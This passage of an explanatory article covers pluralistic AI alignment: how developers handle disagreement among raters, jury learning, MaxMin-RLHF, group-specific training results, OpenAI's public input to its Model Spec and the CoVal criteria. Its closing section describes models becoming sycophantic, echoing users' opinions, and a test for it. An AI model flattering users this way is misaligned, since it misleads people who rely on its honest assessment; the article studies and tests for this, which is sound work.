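If 70% of people prefer B, a prediction of 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, while 0.5 scores 0.75 and 1 scores 0.70. The AI rater therefore scores highest over many comparisons by predicting the true share, even though it never receives more than one vote on any of them.

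With a fixed budget of 50,000 labels, training on one label for each of 50,000 prompts worked better than training on ten for each of 5,000. A small model, Gemma 2 9B, matched the majority's choice 87.1% of the time with single labels and 83.1% with ten labels per prompt. It was worse at predicting how divided the raters were, with a typical error of about 28 percentage points, compared with 29 for the original model after a simple rescaling of its confidence.

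A more serious limitation is that the labels came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen characters. The experiment shows that an AI rater can learn to predict a spread of opinion, but not that this spread resembles the one among people. AI models asked to answer as people from different countries have often agreed with one another more than real people do.

### Juries and separate models

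A developer can also predict what each rater would think of a new text, then decide whose opinions should count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) does this with imaginary juries. The developer reserves seats for people with particular characteristics, for example by setting aside half for women. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching raters from the dataset, predicts each juror's score and averages the scores within each jury. The verdict is the median of those averages.

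The allocation of seats can decide the outcome. Suppose 80% of the people a comment insults would call it harmful, but only 30% of everyone else would. On average, 35% of jurors will object if the insulted group gets a tenth of the seats, and 55% will if it gets half. A majority vote also allocates influence, based on who happened to take the rating job, but a jury lets people see the allocation and challenge it.

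Predicting individual raters' judgments can recover minority views that a majority vote would erase, but it requires a dataset that identifies its raters and has enough ratings from each. Reserving jury seats by nationality or gender is a crude way to represent opinions, since people within a group often disagree with each other more than the group averages differ. The jurors' verdicts are also predictions, so possibly no member of the insulted group has read the comment.

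Developers can instead train a separate model for each group, or blend several models' internal settings to suit a particular user. They can also train one model on a weighted sum of different groups' rewards, though Xu and colleagues warn that this often obscures minority preferences.

A method called MaxMin-RLHF optimizes for the group that the model serves worst. Suppose 80% of users give answer A a 9 and answer B a 7, while the other 20% give A a 2 and B a 6. A has the higher average, 7.6 against 6.8, but MaxMin-RLHF would favour B because its lowest group rating is 6, against 2 for A. Choosing B lowers the majority's rating by two points and raises the minority's by four. The result depends on which groups the developer chose to measure.

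Adapting to individuals avoids having to define groups. For example, a model could give shorter answers just to the people who ask for them. But new users have no history to learn from, and remembering people's preferences raises privacy questions.

### Answers that show several views

A single answer can also present more than one view. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court that issues one binding ruling but publishes the judges' dissenting opinions. A chatbot could recommend one option and explain why a reasonable person might choose another. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues in which an AI mediator combined people's written opinions into group statements and helped small groups find common ground on divisive political issues.

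Including every view in an answer suits questions about values better than requests for a quick decision. It makes the answer longer, and someone who asks which of two restaurants to book may not want an account of how diners disagree. It can also make a false claim look respectable by setting it beside a true one.

### Training on different groups' feedback

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested how such choices affect trained models. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers trained seven open models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of these ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' new answers.

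Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on the same measure than models trained on Black participants'. Ali and colleagues describe these gaps as roughly three to five percentage points.

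These results don't show that some groups give better feedback. Black and conservative participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did, so the groups may have had different standards. GPT-4o-mini judged every model by one standard. If Black participants had scored the results, the model trained on their ratings might have scored highest. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human experts' judgments 85% of the time, but we don't know whether each group would have agreed with those experts.

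The treatment of disagreement made a bigger difference. In each case, the table compares toxicity with that of the model before training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | -0.242 |
| Average rating | -0.229 |
| Majority rating | -0.158 |
| One rater's rating | -0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | -0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasize that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and they conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, even though it also merges disagreement into one number. Majority voting may have done worse mainly because it ignores how far apart the scores are. If three raters give an answer 1, 4 and 4, the majority rating is 4 and the average is 3, so only the average reflects the first rater's strong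 disagreement.

A simpler explanation for the poor result with unanimous ratings may be that too little training data remained. Raters gave different scores to about 85% of the answers, so requiring full agreement removed most of them.

The rating scale mattered less. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and two-point ratings by 0.198. Participants used only the five-point scale, and the researchers merged its points to create the shorter ones. They also dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version, which may explain part of its weaker result.

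Ali and colleagues compared two training methods using ratings of both toxicity and emotional awareness. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. GRPO's results can depend heavily on its settings and on how it scores new answers, so this comparison is limited evidence about the two methods in general.

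The two goals also conflicted in the comparison. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.243 when that was its only goal. Adding emotional awareness as a second goal reduced that improvement by about a third and produced no statistically significant gain in emotional awareness.

### Public input to written rules

A developer can write rules for these choices and ask the public about them, instead of leaving the choices inside a reward model. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The company's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts on subjects where values differ. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

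People agreed with the AI's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate support for the Model Spec itself, because the spec is open to interpretation and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the AI applied it.

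OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. One adopted change clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience regardless of the party or politician involved, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that many participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more research and product work.

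OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling the public on political targeting. Someone who rates one persuasive message can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a different version to each of a million voters. But OpenAI also chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the final decision, and it didn't ask participants whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant. The public's role was therefore advisory. The company also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their conflicts for later work.

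Rankings don't show why people disagree. Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT* describes an earlier OpenAI-funded trial that gathered moral intuitions from 500 Americans on divisive topics, such as how a chatbot should respond to a request for abortion advice. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with the participants in OpenAI's 2025 study. Participants rated written criteria for each answer from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own.

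The full collection keeps conflicting criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion discourages moral or religious commentary, while another favors including relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four popular criteria that don't conflict.

Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions with 982 people and 140 prompts. When one answer met the criteria better than another, individual participants preferred it a little over 60% of the time. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking of two answers about 75% of the time. The short version did as well as the full one, so removing the conflicting criteria seemed to do no harm. But this test measures agreement with the crowd, so it could easily miss harm that affected only a minority. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views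 among their participants.

### Noise, information or an end in itself

According to Xu and colleagues, researchers treated disagreement between raters as noise to remove when early language systems performed narrow tasks, such as finding names in a text. As the tasks became more subjective, such as detecting hate speech, many researchers came to see disagreement as information that could improve a model. Xu and colleagues want developers to go further and treat it as an end in itself, because it reflects the variety of human values.

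They mean only human label variation, the term researchers use for disagreement between people who have valid reasons for their ratings. They recommend recruiting raters who reflect the population a model will serve, publishing each person's ratings and collecting several kinds of feedback. They also want to keep ties, which show that raters are indifferent rather than divided. All this costs more, and they argue for it without new experiments.

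The best reason to treat a minority's views as important in themselves, and not only as information, is that information is valuable only when it helps with some goal. If a developer wanted a higher average score and could get it by dropping the minority's ratings, the information in those ratings would give the developer no reason to keep them.

One plausible reason to keep conflicting ratings separate is that people deserve to be heard on how a widely used model behaves. This seems a better reason than valuing the disagreement itself, since two groups could talk and come to agree without necessarily losing anything of value. A developer can keep the separate ratings, much as a court publishes dissents, and still train the model to give a single answer.

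### Facts and safety limits

If only a minority of raters notice that an answer recommends a dangerous dose, a developer who treats their ratings as noise will train the model to give that answer. Treating the disagreement as information would lead the developer to ask a pharmacist. Xu and colleagues don't count mistakes as legitimate variation, so their position doesn't require the model to present both doses as valid views. But they acknowledge that the two are still hard to tell apart, so the developer has to check the facts first.

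Personalisation would make such errors worse. Some participants in the Bangalore study wrongly believed that antibiotics help with colds, and a model that learned what each user liked might keep recommending antibiotics to people with that belief. Their ratings could still properly influence how the model explains the correct advice.

Adding helpfulness and safety scores together allows a large benefit to the user to outweigh a serious harm to someone else. Suppose a harmful answer gets 9 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, while a refusal gets 3 and 7. The harmful answer wins by 11 to 10. If the developer first rejects every answer that scores below 5 for safety, the refusal wins no matter how helpful the harmful answer is.

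Raters disagree about where such limits belong. Their disagreement can help a developer find limits that are too strict or too loose, and can be a reason to revise the rules later. But a developer can't give each group its own limit when people outside the group would bear the risk.

### Norms that harm other people

A group's shared norms may harm people who have no say in the ratings. One *CoVal* prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants a legal way to avoid hiring them. On average, participants opposed helping the manager, even within the law. Different participants might have favored it.

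Majority voting would protect the women applying for the job only if most raters objected. A model trained separately for people who share the manager's view could learn to help. MaxMin-RLHF could have the same effect if the developer counted those people as a group and they were the least satisfied with refusals. Neither of the last two methods gives any weight to the women's interests unless someone includes them.

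Developers therefore need some limits that don't depend on who is rating. But they could misuse these limits to dismiss norms they merely find strange, as some psychologists once dismissed Black children's dialect. It helps to ask who would be worse off if the model followed the norm, and whether those people accept it. Using taarof with an Iranian user who expects it harms nobody, while helping the manager would deny qualified women jobs.

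Polygyny is harder because people disagree about whether and how much it harms the women involved. The short *CoVal* criteria call for factual economic information in a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality. That is a reasonable compromise for a factual question, but it wouldn't settle what the model should tell a woman who asks whether to enter such a marriage.

### Personalisation and flattery

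A model that adapts to its user may also become sycophantic. Raters may consistently and sincerely favour agreement, so filtering out careless raters wouldn't help.

In October 2026, OpenAI tried to separate adapting an answer's style from echoing the user's opinions. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec because the right style depends on each user's language, culture and preferences. Users may ask the model to take a particular viewpoint, but it shouldn't adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it.

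The new version also lets the model use what it knows about the user's priorities, as long as it shows its assumptions and lets the user correct them. For example, it might favour a job offer with predictable hours because the user once said these mattered. OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the document. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi objects that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

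A developer can test for flattery by changing only the opinion in a prompt, such as by having the user describe the same business plan once with enthusiasm and once with doubt. The model may reasonably be gentler in one case, but it shouldn't change its estimate of whether the business will make money. But if the user adds that they would be investing their only savings, the model's advice should change, because that is a fact about the user's situation rather than an opinion.
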